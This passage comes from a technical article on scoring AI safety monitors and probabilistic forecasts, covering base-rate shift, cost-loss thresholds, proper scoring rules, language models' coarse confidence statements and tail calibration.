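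F1 and SEDI can disagree about which model is better. For 20-year floods one day ahead, Hapi scores higher on F1 than a forecast that repeats the last known river flow (0.61 to 0.56), but lower on SEDI because it catches slightly fewer floods. Against RiverMamba, another AI model, Hapi's lead in F1 is statistically significant in all 21 comparisons, but its lead in SEDI is significant in only six. Zhang and colleagues applied the same flood levels to every model without adjusting for the number of warnings. One day ahead, Hapi forecast about 31% fewer 100-year floods than occurred, so part of the difference in SEDI may reflect its tendency to forecast too few floods.

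### When harm is rarer in deployment than in the test

AI developers face a different base rate in deployment than in testing, a problem weather services rarely have. Because harmful requests are rare, developers add extra ones to their test sets, often until half the cases are harmful. Suppose a broad monitor catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 2% of harmless ones, while a narrow monitor catches 80% and flags 0.1%. The test set has 1,000 requests of each kind, but in deployment one request in 1,000 is harmful.

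| | Broad, test | Broad, deployment | Narrow, test | Narrow, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 98.0% | 90.0% | 99.9% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 97.8% | 4.3% | 99.9% | 44.5% |
| Critical success index | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Heidke | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| EDS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Peirce | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SEDI | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

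Only the Peirce score and SEDI stay the same when the event becomes more or less common, because they are calculated from the hit rate and the false alarm rate alone. Ferro and Stephenson compare this with medical screening, where the chance that a test detects a disease in someone who has it doesn't depend on how many people have it.

The share of alarms that are true, which engineers call precision, collapses. The ratio of true to false alarms is

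$$\frac{H}{F}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the broad monitor, $H/F$ is 45. Harmful and harmless requests are equally common in the test set, so there are 45 true alarms for every false one. In deployment, only one request in 1,000 is harmful, so the second factor is 1/999 and there are 22 false alarms for every true one. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may stop reading alarms carefully. To make half its alarms true without losing any hits, the broad monitor would have to cut its false alarm rate from 2% to 0.09%. At that rate, 1,000 harmless test cases would produce about one false alarm, which is too few to measure the rate.

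The critical success index and the Heidke score rank the broad monitor higher in the test but the narrow one higher in deployment. The stable scores rank the broad monitor higher in both, but that doesn't make it the better choice. Per million requests, it catches 100 more harmful ones than the narrow monitor and raises about 19,000 more false alarms, or 190 for each extra catch. Whether the extra catches justify the false alarms depends on what the harm would be and what a review costs.

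Ebert and Milne would not use the share of warnings that prove true even to choose between two equally skilful forecasters. That is defensible for judging skill, since nobody controls the base rate. It is too strict for deciding whether to switch on a monitor, because this share determines how many false warnings reviewers must check for each true one. A developer can measure the hit rate and the false alarm rate on the test set, then combine them with an estimate of the base rate in deployment to calculate any other score they need.

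All of this assumes that the test's harmful requests resemble the harmful requests in deployment, and likewise for the harmless ones. Ferro and Stephenson include this condition in their definition of a score that is independent of the base rate. Test sets for AI often break it by including harmless requests that look dangerous, such as questions about killing mosquitoes. Suppose these lookalikes make up half the harmless test requests, and the broad monitor flags 3.8% of them but only 0.2% of ordinary harmless requests. Its false alarm rate in the test is then 2%, as before. If lookalikes make up only 1% of harmless requests in deployment, the false alarm rate there is 0.24%, and 28% of alarms are true instead of 4.3%. The Peirce score rises only slightly, from 0.88 to 0.90.

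### Probabilities that the scores ignore

The change of base rate also miscalibrates the monitor's stated probabilities. Suppose developers calibrate a monitor on the half-harmful test set. Among test requests that it gives a 99% chance of harm, the odds of harm are 99 to 1. If harmful and harmless requests in deployment are each like those in the test set, moving to deployment divides these odds by 999, to about 0.1 to 1, so only 9% of the requests given a 99% chance of harm are harmful. The monitor is 90 points overconfident on these requests, although its hit rate, false alarm rate, Peirce score and SEDI have not changed. Developers who know both base rates can correct the probabilities by the same calculation.

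These scores cannot detect such overconfidence because they measure how well a system separates events from non-events at one threshold, and the two-by-two table does not record the probability behind each decision. Suppose a monitor flags every request with at least a 50% chance of harm. If its developers changed the probability to 99.9% for every flagged request and 0.1% for every other, the monitor would flag the same requests and get the same scores. But a reviewer who used the probabilities to decide which alarm to open first could no longer tell a 55% chance of harm from a 95% one.

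## Scoring probabilities when errors have unequal costs

Whether a 1% chance of harm justifies an alarm depends on how severe the harm would be and on the drawbacks of raising the alarm. Formulas for scoring stated probabilities also contain implicit assumptions about both.

### When a precaution pays

The cost-loss model reduces the decision to two amounts. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, credit it to a 1922 article by Ångström on weather warnings. A precaution costs $C$ whether or not the event happens, and without it the event causes a loss of $L$. If the event has probability $p$, taking the precaution costs $C$ and going without it costs $pL$ on average. The precaution therefore pays when

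$$p>\frac{C}{L}$$

For example, a health chatbot could send a question to a nurse before answering. If a review costs 5 dollars and a missed emergency costs 5,000 dollars, the cost-loss ratio $c=C/L$ is 0.001. The chatbot should send the nurse every question with more than a 0.1% chance of being an emergency.

A user who takes an unnecessary precaution pays $C$ more than someone who knew the outcome in advance, and a user who misses the event pays $L-C$ more. In units of $L$, a false alarm costs $c$ and a miss costs $1-c$. When $c = 0.001$, a miss costs 999 times as much as a false alarm.

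An evaluator may need to adapt the model. $L$ should include only the loss that the precaution prevents, so if nurses catch 80% of the emergencies they review, the threshold rises to 0.125%. The model also treats each decision separately, but if the nurses have time for only 100 questions a day, the chatbot has to send them the 100 riskiest. For that situation, Flores and colleagues recommend measures of how well a system ranks its cases.

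### Proper scores as sums of decisions

Users with different costs act at different thresholds. For a user with threshold $c$, a forecast $p$ followed by the outcome $y$ causes the loss

$$S_c(p,y)=\begin{cases}c & \text{if } y=0 \text{ and } p>c\quad\text{(false alarm)}\\ 1-c & \text{if } y=1 \text{ and } p\le c\quad\text{(miss)}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that, under mild technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of these losses over all thresholds:

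$$S(p,y)=\int_0^1 S_c(p,y)\,w(c)\,dc$$

Choosing a proper score therefore means choosing $w(c)$, the weight on each cost-loss ratio $c$. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that the score is strictly proper if this weight is positive almost everywhere.

The Brier score has a constant weight of 2. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of $p$ leads everyone with a threshold below $p$ to take an unnecessary precaution. Their weighted losses add up to $\int_0^p 2c\,dc=p^2$, which is the Brier score for a non-event. The log score has the weight $1/(c(1-c))$. If the event does happen, everyone with a threshold of $p$ or more has taken no precaution, and their weighted losses add up to $\int_p^1 dc/c=-\ln p$.

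| Thresholds | Share of the Brier score's weight | Weight in the log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.09% | 2.3 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.9% | 2.3 |
| 1% to 10% | 9% | 2.4 |
| 10% to 90% | 80% | 4.4 |

The log score's weights can't be turned into shares because their total is infinite. Near zero, each tenfold range of thresholds gets about the same weight.

A developer who picks the Brier score may not realize that it gives all thresholds below 1% a combined 1% of the weight. If a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold that matters is about 0.1%, well within that range.

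### The Brier score near zero

If the true chance of an emergency is 1% and the chatbot states 0.01%, every user with a threshold between the two numbers skips a precaution that would have paid. With the nurse's costs, each such question carries an expected loss of 50 dollars that a 5-dollar review would have prevented. Yet the expected Brier score rises by only $(0.01-0.0001)^2$, or about 0.0001. The expected log score rises by

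$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.0001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.9999}\approx0.036$$

The two scores have different scales, so it is fairer to compare their penalties for a second, harmless error. If a forecast states 51% when the truth is 50%, the Brier penalty is also about 0.0001. The log penalty is 0.0002, about 1/180 of the log penalty for the understated emergency.

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should give up the Brier score because it can favor a forecast that rules out a possible event. If an event has a true probability of 1 in 10, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 1 in 4. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, zero also scores better than 1 in 400. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, show that, for any event with a true probability below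 one half, a forecast of zero scores better on average than any forecast more than twice the true probability. Their main example uses a probability of 0.001, comparable to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster.

Jewson argues from intuition, but users' thresholds explain the result. When the true probability is 10%, a forecast of zero misleads users with thresholds below 10%, and a forecast of 25% misleads users with thresholds between 10% and 25%. The second range is wider, so if all thresholds matter equally, the forecast of zero does less harm. Jewson's objection holds for users who would suffer badly from a miss, because their thresholds are close to zero.

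### The log score and its drawbacks

In *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022), climate researchers chose the log score because it is more sensitive to probabilities near 0 and 1. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

A score can be sensitive to small probabilities without favoring caution. If the true probability is 0.1%, stating 1% worsens the expected log score by 0.0067, while stating 0.01% worsens it by 0.0014. The log score therefore penalizes a tenfold overstatement of the danger about five times as heavily as a tenfold understatement. The Brier score is much less balanced, penalizing the overstatement 100 times as heavily.

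The best-known objection to the log score is that one certain and wrong forecast makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts were. Rounding alone can cause this. If a model states only whole percentages, it rounds a 0.3% chance to 0%, and its average becomes infinite the first time such an event happens. Evaluators can replace 0% with a small floor, but the choice of floor then largely determines the result. If one forecast in 1,000 is certain and wrong, it adds 0.007 to the average with a floor of 1 in 1,000, and 0.028 with a floor of 1 in a trillion.

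Mislabelled cases cause a similar problem. Suppose graders mistakenly mark 10 of 10,000 harmless requests as harmful. A monitor that correctly gave every request a 0.001% chance of harm gets a logarithmic score of 0.0115, while one that gave every request a 0.1% chance gets 0.0079, which is better because lower scores are better. The second monitor also has the better Brier score, but only by about a millionth. Serafini and colleagues note that a few observations can likewise dominate earthquake tests that compare forecasts by their likelihoods.

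### Murphy diagrams and relative economic value

Even the log score can favour the wrong monitor when misses are very costly. Imagine two monitors that rate the same 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful:

| Monitor | Stated chance of harm | Requests | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.01% | 9,900 | 20 |
| Bold | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Cautious | 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 |
| Cautious | 9.1% | 1,000 | 91 |

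The cautious monitor is perfectly calibrated. Among the requests that the bold monitor rates as almost certainly safe, harm is 20 times as common as it predicts. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns that a model can have a low Brier score and still be poorly calibrated. The bold monitor is an example, with a Brier score of 0.0036 against the cautious monitor's 0.0092. It also has the better log score, 0.024 against 0.038, because it separates most of the harmful requests sharply from the rest.

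An evaluator can calculate the loss at each threshold to see who benefits from which monitor. The next table gives the total loss over the 10,000 requests, in units of $L$, and a measure called relative economic value.

| Cost-loss ratio | Loss, bold | Loss, cautious | Value, bold | Value, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 20.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 20.0 | 10.8 | −0.01 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 20.0 | 18.0 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
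| 5% | 20.0 | 54.0 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 50.0 | 0.60 | 0 |

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) introduced the name "Murphy diagram" for a plot of average loss against the threshold. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights. The monitors' curves cross at about 1.2%, and the cautious monitor is the better choice for a user with a threshold between 0.01% and 1.2%. Ehm and colleagues also plot the difference between two curves with a 95% confidence band, to show at which thresholds the gap might be due to chance.

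Relative economic value compares the loss with what the user could achieve without any forecasts, by always taking the precaution or never taking it, whichever is cheaper:

$$V(c)=1-\frac{\text{loss with the forecasts}}{\min(\text{loss if always acting},\ \text{loss if never acting})}$$

Perfect forecasts have a value of 1, and forecasts that save nothing have a value of 0. At a ratio of 0.05%, reviewing all 10,000 requests would cost 5.0 in unnecessary reviews, while relying on the bold monitor would cost 20. The monitor's value is therefore −3.0, and the user would do better to review everything.

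This measure is often highest when the cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, here 1%, because both fixed policies do badly there. The two monitors score equally well at that ratio, so a developer who reports only the peak value gives no warning to users who have much more to lose from a miss.

### Limiting the score to plausible thresholds

Someone who has to choose between two releases may want one number instead of a curve. Flores and colleagues average the loss over only the thresholds between $a$ and $b$ that a real user might have. They first clip each forecast, which means raising anything below $a$ to $a$ and lowering anything above $b$ to $b$. For thresholds spread evenly over the range, the average loss is then

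$$\frac{1}{2(b-a)}\,\mathbb E\Big[(y-\operatorname{clip}(p))^2-(y-\operatorname{clip}(y))^2\Big]$$

The theorem in their main text omits the 2, although their own proof yields it. The omission doesn't affect any ranking.

For thresholds from 0.05% to 0.5%, the average loss per 10,000 requests is 20.0 for the bold monitor and 11.2 for the cautious one, which reverses their ranking under the full Brier and log scores. A similar formula clips the log score and spreads the thresholds evenly over log odds. Clipping keeps the score finite because a forecast that is certain and wrong gets no larger penalty than a forecast at the edge of the range.

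A clipped score is proper but not strictly proper. If the true probability is below $a$, every forecast below $a$ gets the same expected score. An honest forecast still gets the best expected score, though others may tie with it, and the score doesn't distinguish a forecast of 0.04% from one of zero. That doesn't matter as long as every user's threshold really lies within the range.

Flores and colleagues tested the approach on models that predict breast cancer. Doctors often recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen when a patient's risk exceeds a threshold, but they disagree about where to set it, with values ranging from 1.66% in older standards to 3% in current US guidance. The researchers compared two logistic models, a standard XGBoost model (a common type of machine-learning model), and a second XGBoost model trained with a decision threshold of 2%.

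| | Other three models | XGBoost, 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log score | 0.155–0.156 | 0.193 |
| Brier score, 1.66% to 3% only | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Log score, 1.66% to 3% only | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The last model is the worst overall but the best in the range where doctors make the decision. Small shifts in that range don't change the ranking, but a much wider range does. An evaluator should therefore fix the range before seeing any results, or a developer could pick one that favours its own model.

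Another option is to keep every threshold but give some much more weight. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) uses an uneven weight function for clinical predictions, and *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores AI agents with weights proportional to $c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1}$. Setting $\alpha=\beta=1$ gives the Brier score. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=99$, 63% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%. These scores are strictly proper for all positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Flores and colleagues prefer a plain range of thresholds because practitioners find it hard to choose or justify the parameters that control the spread of such weights.

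Few AI researchers evaluate models with proper scores. Flores and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, examine 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning, fairness and health. Fewer than 15% of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers used proper scores. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of the three conferences. It uses a single threshold of one half, which gives equal weight to a missed danger and a false alarm.

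### When the base rate is uncertain too

Evaluators may know the costs of errors better than they know how common harm will be in deployment. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) therefore fix the cost ratio and average over a range of base rates. For each base rate, they correct the model's probabilities with the same calculation that adapts a monitor from a half-harmful test set to ordinary traffic, then compute the benefit of the resulting decisions. The average weights log odds evenly, so in a range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, about half the weight falls on each side of 1 in 1,000. The result is again a clipped log score.

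They applied the approach to predictions of death in hospital. The predictions ranked African American patients by risk better than they ranked Caucasian patients, but the stated probabilities were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for Caucasian patients. An evaluator who looked only at ranking would have concluded that the model served African American patients better. The clipped score puts the differences in ranking and calibration in the same units, so an evaluator can compare them. There is too little data for firm conclusions about these groups, since only about a tenth of the patients were African American and about a tenth of patients died.

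As with any correction for a changed base rate, the test cases have to resemble those in deployment. The method also handles only one kind of uncertainty well. If costs and base rates both vary, the formulas become so hard to interpret that the paper leaves the problem to future work.

### Outcomes that vary in severity

An AI agent's mistake may cost a company ten dollars or ten million. A forecast can cover all these possibilities by giving the probability $F(z)$ that the loss will be at most $z$. For each size of loss $z$, "the loss exceeds $z$" is a yes-or-no event, and the forecast gets a Brier score for it. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up these Brier scores over all sizes. The threshold-weighted version, one of two that Allen and colleagues recommend for high-impact weather, gives each size a weight:

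$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf 1[y\le z]\bigr)^2\,w(z)\,dz$$

The thresholds here are sizes of loss, unlike $c$, which was a probability at which someone acts. To focus on losses above 1 million dollars, an evaluator sets the weight to 1 above that amount and 0 below it. This gives the same score as raising every smaller loss to 1 million dollars, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then calculating the ordinary CRPS.

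Suppose the true chance of a 10-million-dollar loss is 10%, and otherwise there is no loss. An honest forecaster states these probabilities, and an alarmist always predicts the 10-million loss. In millions of dollars, their scores are:

| | No loss (90% of cases) | 10-million loss (10% of cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.09 | 7.29 | 0.81 |
| Alarmist | 9.00 | 0 | 8.10 |

The honest forecaster wins easily. If the evaluator deleted the mild outcomes, only the middle column of scores would remain and the alarmist would win, which is the forecaster's dilemma again. Threshold weighting avoids this because the weights don't depend on the outcome. It applies a proper score at each size of loss, and a sum of proper scores with fixed, non-negative weights is still proper. Mild outcomes still count against anyone who gave severe losses too much probability. Clipped Brier and log scores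 also keep every case and weight only the thresholds, so they stay proper too.

Allen and colleagues also discuss an outcome-weighted CRPS, which stays proper in another way. When the loss exceeds the threshold, it scores only the part of the forecast above the threshold, rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. It can show whether a forecaster misjudged how bad a disaster would be, but it doesn't score the stated chance of one, so the evaluator has to add a separate score for that. Both versions are still averages, and no average score can fully verify the tail of a forecast.

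### What an AI evaluator has to supply

No formula gives the range of cost-loss ratios. Flores and colleagues suggest setting it with the reasoning doctors already use to choose thresholds. A threshold is too low if the precaution would do more harm than it could realistically prevent, and too high if nobody would demand that much certainty before acting. For a health chatbot, the evaluator needs to estimate the cost of a nurse's time and the loss from a missed emergency, and even wide limits on these estimates are better than none.

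The confidence scale also needs several values inside that range. If thresholds run from 0.05% to 0.5%, the model must distinguish 99.9% confidence from 99.7%. Whole percentages offer only 99% and 100%, which lie on either side of the range. Some scales are much coarser. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) prompts models to choose one of ten classes, and the highest, "Almost certain", runs from 0.9 to 1. An answer with a 1-in-20 chance of being wrong would get the same label as one with a 1-in-10,000 chance.

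### How coarsely language models state confidence

A finer scale helps only if models use it. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in whole numbers from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. The models each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. GPT-5.2 most often gave a rating of 95, and it was right 85% of the time when it did. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

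Gemini's log score on such a record is infinite. Relabelling 100 as 79% would make it finite, but a user who should check every answer with more than a 0.1% chance of error would still have to check them all. The error rates on these exam-style questions don't apply to emergencies, but the tendency to give a few round numbers may well. It appeared in all six models and persisted under more random sampling in the two that Dai and Wang tested this way.

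Dai and Wang recommend having models state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 20. They measured how much of the available information about correctness the stated confidence captured, where 1 means all of it. Moving from a 0–100 scale to 0–20 raised this measure for all six models, including from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini and from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2. But the 0–20 scale has nothing between 95% and 100%, so it is useless for rare disasters even though it works best for ordinary questions. Stretching the top of the scale may not help. When Dai and Wang offered a scale from 60 to 100, the models' answers clustered near 100 and the measure fell for all six. They didn't try asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000".

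Training a model with a proper score doesn't necessarily spread out its confidence values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three small reasoning models gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and that wrong answers also got high values. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, was then trained with a reward based on the Brier score. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but it still used only a few values and became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

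This happens because, in this kind of training, a model learns from the rewards for values it actually states. A value it almost never states therefore gets almost no reinforcement, even if it would score best. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by first fine-tuning the model on examples spread evenly across the confidence scale. Their target values combine whether an answer was right with the success rate over 50 attempts at the same question, which gives steps of one percentage point. The method can teach a model to say 40%, but the highest target short of certainty is 99%, so the targets can't teach it to distinguish 99% from 99.9%.

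*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the language model that Apple lets developers use on its devices. The model's stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8%, with an ECE of 0.70, and separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Agreement between five sampled answers did better, ranking a right answer above a wrong one about 75% of the time on trivia questions. But five samples allow only a handful of confidence levels. To tell a 0.1% rate of disagreement from a 1% rate, an evaluator would need a thousand or more samples for each question. Token probabilities provide a much finer scale, but not all evaluators have access to them.

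## Checking calibration in the tail

Even a score that concentrates on severe outcomes is an average, so a forecast can score almost perfectly while badly understating the worst outcomes. Statisticians have proved that no proper score avoids this problem, so they have developed separate checks for the tail, meaning the outcomes beyond a high threshold. In 2026, weather researchers used these checks in a dispute over whether AI models fail on record heat.

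### Why a good score does not certify the tail

Suppose mistakes by a company's AI agents cost it 1 million dollars a month on average. In 99% of months, the chance that the loss exceeds $t$ million is $e^{-t}$. In the other 1%, the average loss is the same but that chance is $1/(1+t)^2$, which makes very large losses much more likely. Nobody can tell in advance which kind a month will be. A forecaster who doesn't know about the second kind forecasts $e^{-t}$ every month.

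| Monthly loss above | True chance | Forecast chance | True chance divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 1 in 144 | 1 in 148 | 1.03 |
| 10 million | 1 in 7,800 | 1 in 22,000 | 2.8 |
| 20 million | 1 in 44,000 | 1 in 485 million | 11,000 |

The error barely changes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $G$ is the true distribution and $F$ the forecast, the expected score is worse than the best possible one by $\int(F-G)^2\,dz$, which is 2.60 dollars here on a score of about 502,000 dollars. The error also barely changes the threshold-weighted CRPS. If only losses above 20 million dollars count, the gap is less than half a cent on a score of 476 dollars.

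Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, proved that this can happen with any weighted CRPS. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, extended the result to every proper scoring rule $S$. However small a tolerance $\varepsilon$ the evaluator picks, some forecast $F$ has the wrong tail and still satisfies

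$$\bigl|\,\mathbb E_G[S(F,Y)]-\mathbb E_G[S(G,Y)]\,\bigr|\le\varepsilon$$

Here, a wrong tail can mean that the true chance of exceeding $t$, divided by the forecast chance, grows without limit as $t$ rises. The company's losses show how to build such a forecast. If the second kind of month becomes ten times rarer, the gap in the CRPS shrinks by a factor of about 100, but the ratio in the last column still grows without limit.

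No one can design a score that rewards the right answer about the tail itself, either. Suppose forecasters state only the tail index, a number for how slowly the chance of exceeding $t$ falls as $t$ grows, and the correct index always gets the best expected score. If a light-tailed distribution is mixed with a heavy-tailed one, the expected penalty for each index is a weighted average that changes smoothly with the proportions, so the two indices tie at some mixture. But a mixture with even a little of the heavy-tailed distribution has a heavy tail, so the heavy-tail index should always have the lower expected penalty. Brehmer and Strokorb conclude from this contradiction that no such score exists.

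The true forecast still has the best expected score, but the theorem means that the advantage of a correct tail can be too small to detect in any realistic record. Moderate errors can also be hard to interpret from a score. In one of Taillardat and colleagues' examples, the value that outcomes exceed once in 1,000 times is about 10. By their formula, a forecast that puts this value at 4 and another that puts it at 21 both have an average CRPS of 0.68, against 0.58 for the true forecast, so you can't tell from the score alone which of the two understates the danger.

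### Occurrence and severity

In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) check whether outcomes exceed a high threshold $t$ as often as forecast, and whether the outcomes above $t$ are as severe as forecast.

Write $F_i(t)$ for the probability that forecast $i$ gives to an outcome of at most $t$. The first check is the occurrence ratio, the number of events observed divided by the number the forecasts implied:

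$$\text{occurrence ratio}=\frac{\text{number of outcomes } y_i>t}{\sum_i\bigl(1-F_i(t)\bigr)}$$

For the second check, the evaluator takes each outcome above the threshold and finds its percentile within the part of the forecast that lies above the threshold:

$$z_i=\frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}$$

If the forecasts get severity right, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If too many fall near 1, the severe outcomes were worse than forecast. Allen and colleagues call a forecaster tail calibrated if the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the percentiles approach an even spread as the threshold rises towards the highest possible outcome. Real records are finite, so evaluators use one or more fixed thresholds.

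An AI agent might forecast the loss from each of 1,000 tasks before starting it. If it gives 900 tasks a 1% chance of losing more than 10,000 dollars and the other 100 an 11% chance, its forecasts imply 9 + 11 = 20 such losses. If 30 occur, the occurrence ratio is 30/20 = 1.5.

Suppose every forecast also implies that losses above the threshold exceed it by 10,000 dollars on average and follow an exponential distribution. That divides them into four equally likely ranges:

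| Loss in dollars | Expected among the 30 losses | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 12,900 | 7.5 | 3 |
| 12,900 to 16,900 | 7.5 | 4 |
| 16,900 to 23,900 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Above 23,900 | 7.5 | 16 |

Large losses were more common and more severe than forecast. The last row shows the combined effect of these two errors, which multiply. The original forecasts implied 5 losses above 23,900 dollars (a quarter of 20), but 16 occurred, more than three times as many.

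### Why overall calibration is not enough

The usual check on forecasts divides the whole forecast distribution into ten equally likely bins and counts the outcomes in each. If the forecasts are calibrated, each bin should contain about 100 of the agent's 1,000 outcomes, though chance alone typically moves that number by 9 or 10. The ten extra large losses would add at most ten cases to the top bin, so an evaluator would probably not notice them.

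A longer record would solve that problem, but errors can also cancel exactly. Allen and colleagues discuss an "unfocused" forecaster, first described in 2007. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and noise, both with a standard deviation of 1. The forecaster knows the predictable part but centres only half the probability on it. The other half is centred one unit too high or too low, at random. The outcomes fall evenly across the forecast percentiles, so the forecaster passes the overall check however long the record. But outcomes exceed 4 0.23% of the time, while the forecasts give this an average probability of 0.55%, so the occurrence ratio is 0.43. Forecasts that are too high add much more probability to the tail than forecasts that are too low remove.

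### Why selecting severe outcomes is valid here

The severity check uses only cases that ended badly. Measuring ordinary error on such cases alone usually makes even a perfect forecaster look bad, a problem called the forecaster's dilemma. The severity check avoids this because the evaluator cuts the forecast off at the same threshold as the outcomes. Suppose a calibrated system gives the same forecast to many cases. The outcomes above the threshold then follow the part of that forecast above the threshold, so their percentiles within that part spread evenly. This holds for every forecast the system makes, so it also holds for whatever mixture of forecasts the selection leaves, and a calibrated forecaster passes.

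The severity check alone can't identify a forecaster who overstates the chance of crossing the threshold, because it doesn't use that chance. Suppose the true chance of a large loss is 1% and a forecaster always states 50%, but gives the right distribution of losses beyond the threshold. The percentiles will be perfectly even. The occurrence ratio, which is calculated from every case, will be 0.02, showing that the stated chance is far too high.

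Allen and colleagues also show that the occurrence ratio is not enough on its own, using a "misinformed" forecaster whose forecasts are unrelated to the case at hand. In a simpler version of their example, an agent's losses are exponentially distributed, with an average of 1,000 dollars on half its tasks and 10,000 on the other half. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose which of the two distributions to forecast for each task. On average the forecast probabilities are right at every threshold, so the occurrence ratio is 1. But almost every loss above 20,000 dollars comes from the riskier tasks, and half of those got the milder forecast. About 32% of these losses fall beyond the 99th percentile of forecast severity, when only 1% should.

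### Training for the tail and its cost

A model trained with a proper score would learn the right tail if it could represent the true distribution and had unlimited data. Otherwise, training may make its forecasts more precise but less well calibrated. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) examined UK wind speed forecasts from three kinds of model: simple statistical formulas, neural networks that output the parameters of a distribution, and generative networks. None of them was tail calibrated, including the more flexible models.

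The researchers then added a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\text{loss}=\text{average score}+\gamma\times\text{tail miscalibration}$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how much the tail matters. They combine the two checks in one curve to measure tail miscalibration. For each share $u$ of the severe outcomes, they find the percentile below which that share falls and multiply it by the occurrence ratio. The product should equal $u$. For the agent with 30 large losses, half of those losses fall below a percentile just over 0.75. Multiplying that by the occurrence ratio of 1.5 gives more than 1.1, when the result should be 0.5.

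The two errors can hide each other when they are combined. Allen and colleagues multiply the occurrence ratio by the share of severe outcomes below percentile $u$. At $u=0.5$ this gives 1.5 × 7/30 = 0.35, which is much closer to 0.5 than 7/30 (about 0.23) is, because the agent had too many large losses but too few mild ones among them.

The penalty made forecasts of extreme winds more reliable but worsened overall calibration and performance. Developers who use it have to decide how much accuracy on ordinary days to give up.

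### Recalibrating the tail after training

Many users can't retrain the model they rely on, but they can correct its forecasts afterwards with the method in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel and Allen, 2026). Wessel and Allen divide the possible outcomes into intervals, such as prices below and above zero. For each interval, they use past cases to estimate how outcomes were distributed across the percentiles of that part of the forecast, then reshape that part so that outcomes are spread evenly across its percentiles. They then rescale the probabilities of the intervals to match the observed frequencies and join the pieces into one distribution. Users don't need to know a new outcome in advance, because the method adjusts every interval of every forecast.

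This method greatly improved calibration for negative prices in forecasts of the next day's electricity prices, with almost no loss of accuracy. Standard recalibration, which applies one correction to the whole distribution, did not make those forecasts reliable. But the new method guarantees calibration only within the chosen intervals, not overall, and only on the data used to fit it. Applying a standard correction afterwards can undo the calibration within the intervals. The method also needs enough past outcomes in each interval, and the tail has too few.

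Shahroudi and Kull (2026), in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, make a narrower correction with a method they call PostTail. The user fixes one threshold in advance. PostTail corrects the stated chance of crossing it with a smooth curve that has three adjustable numbers, fitted to all past cases. It then corrects the severity, for which it can use only the cases that crossed the threshold. Because these may be few, it can mix the learned correction with no correction at all:

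$$\hat s(u)=(1-\lambda)\,u+\lambda\,\hat H(u)$$

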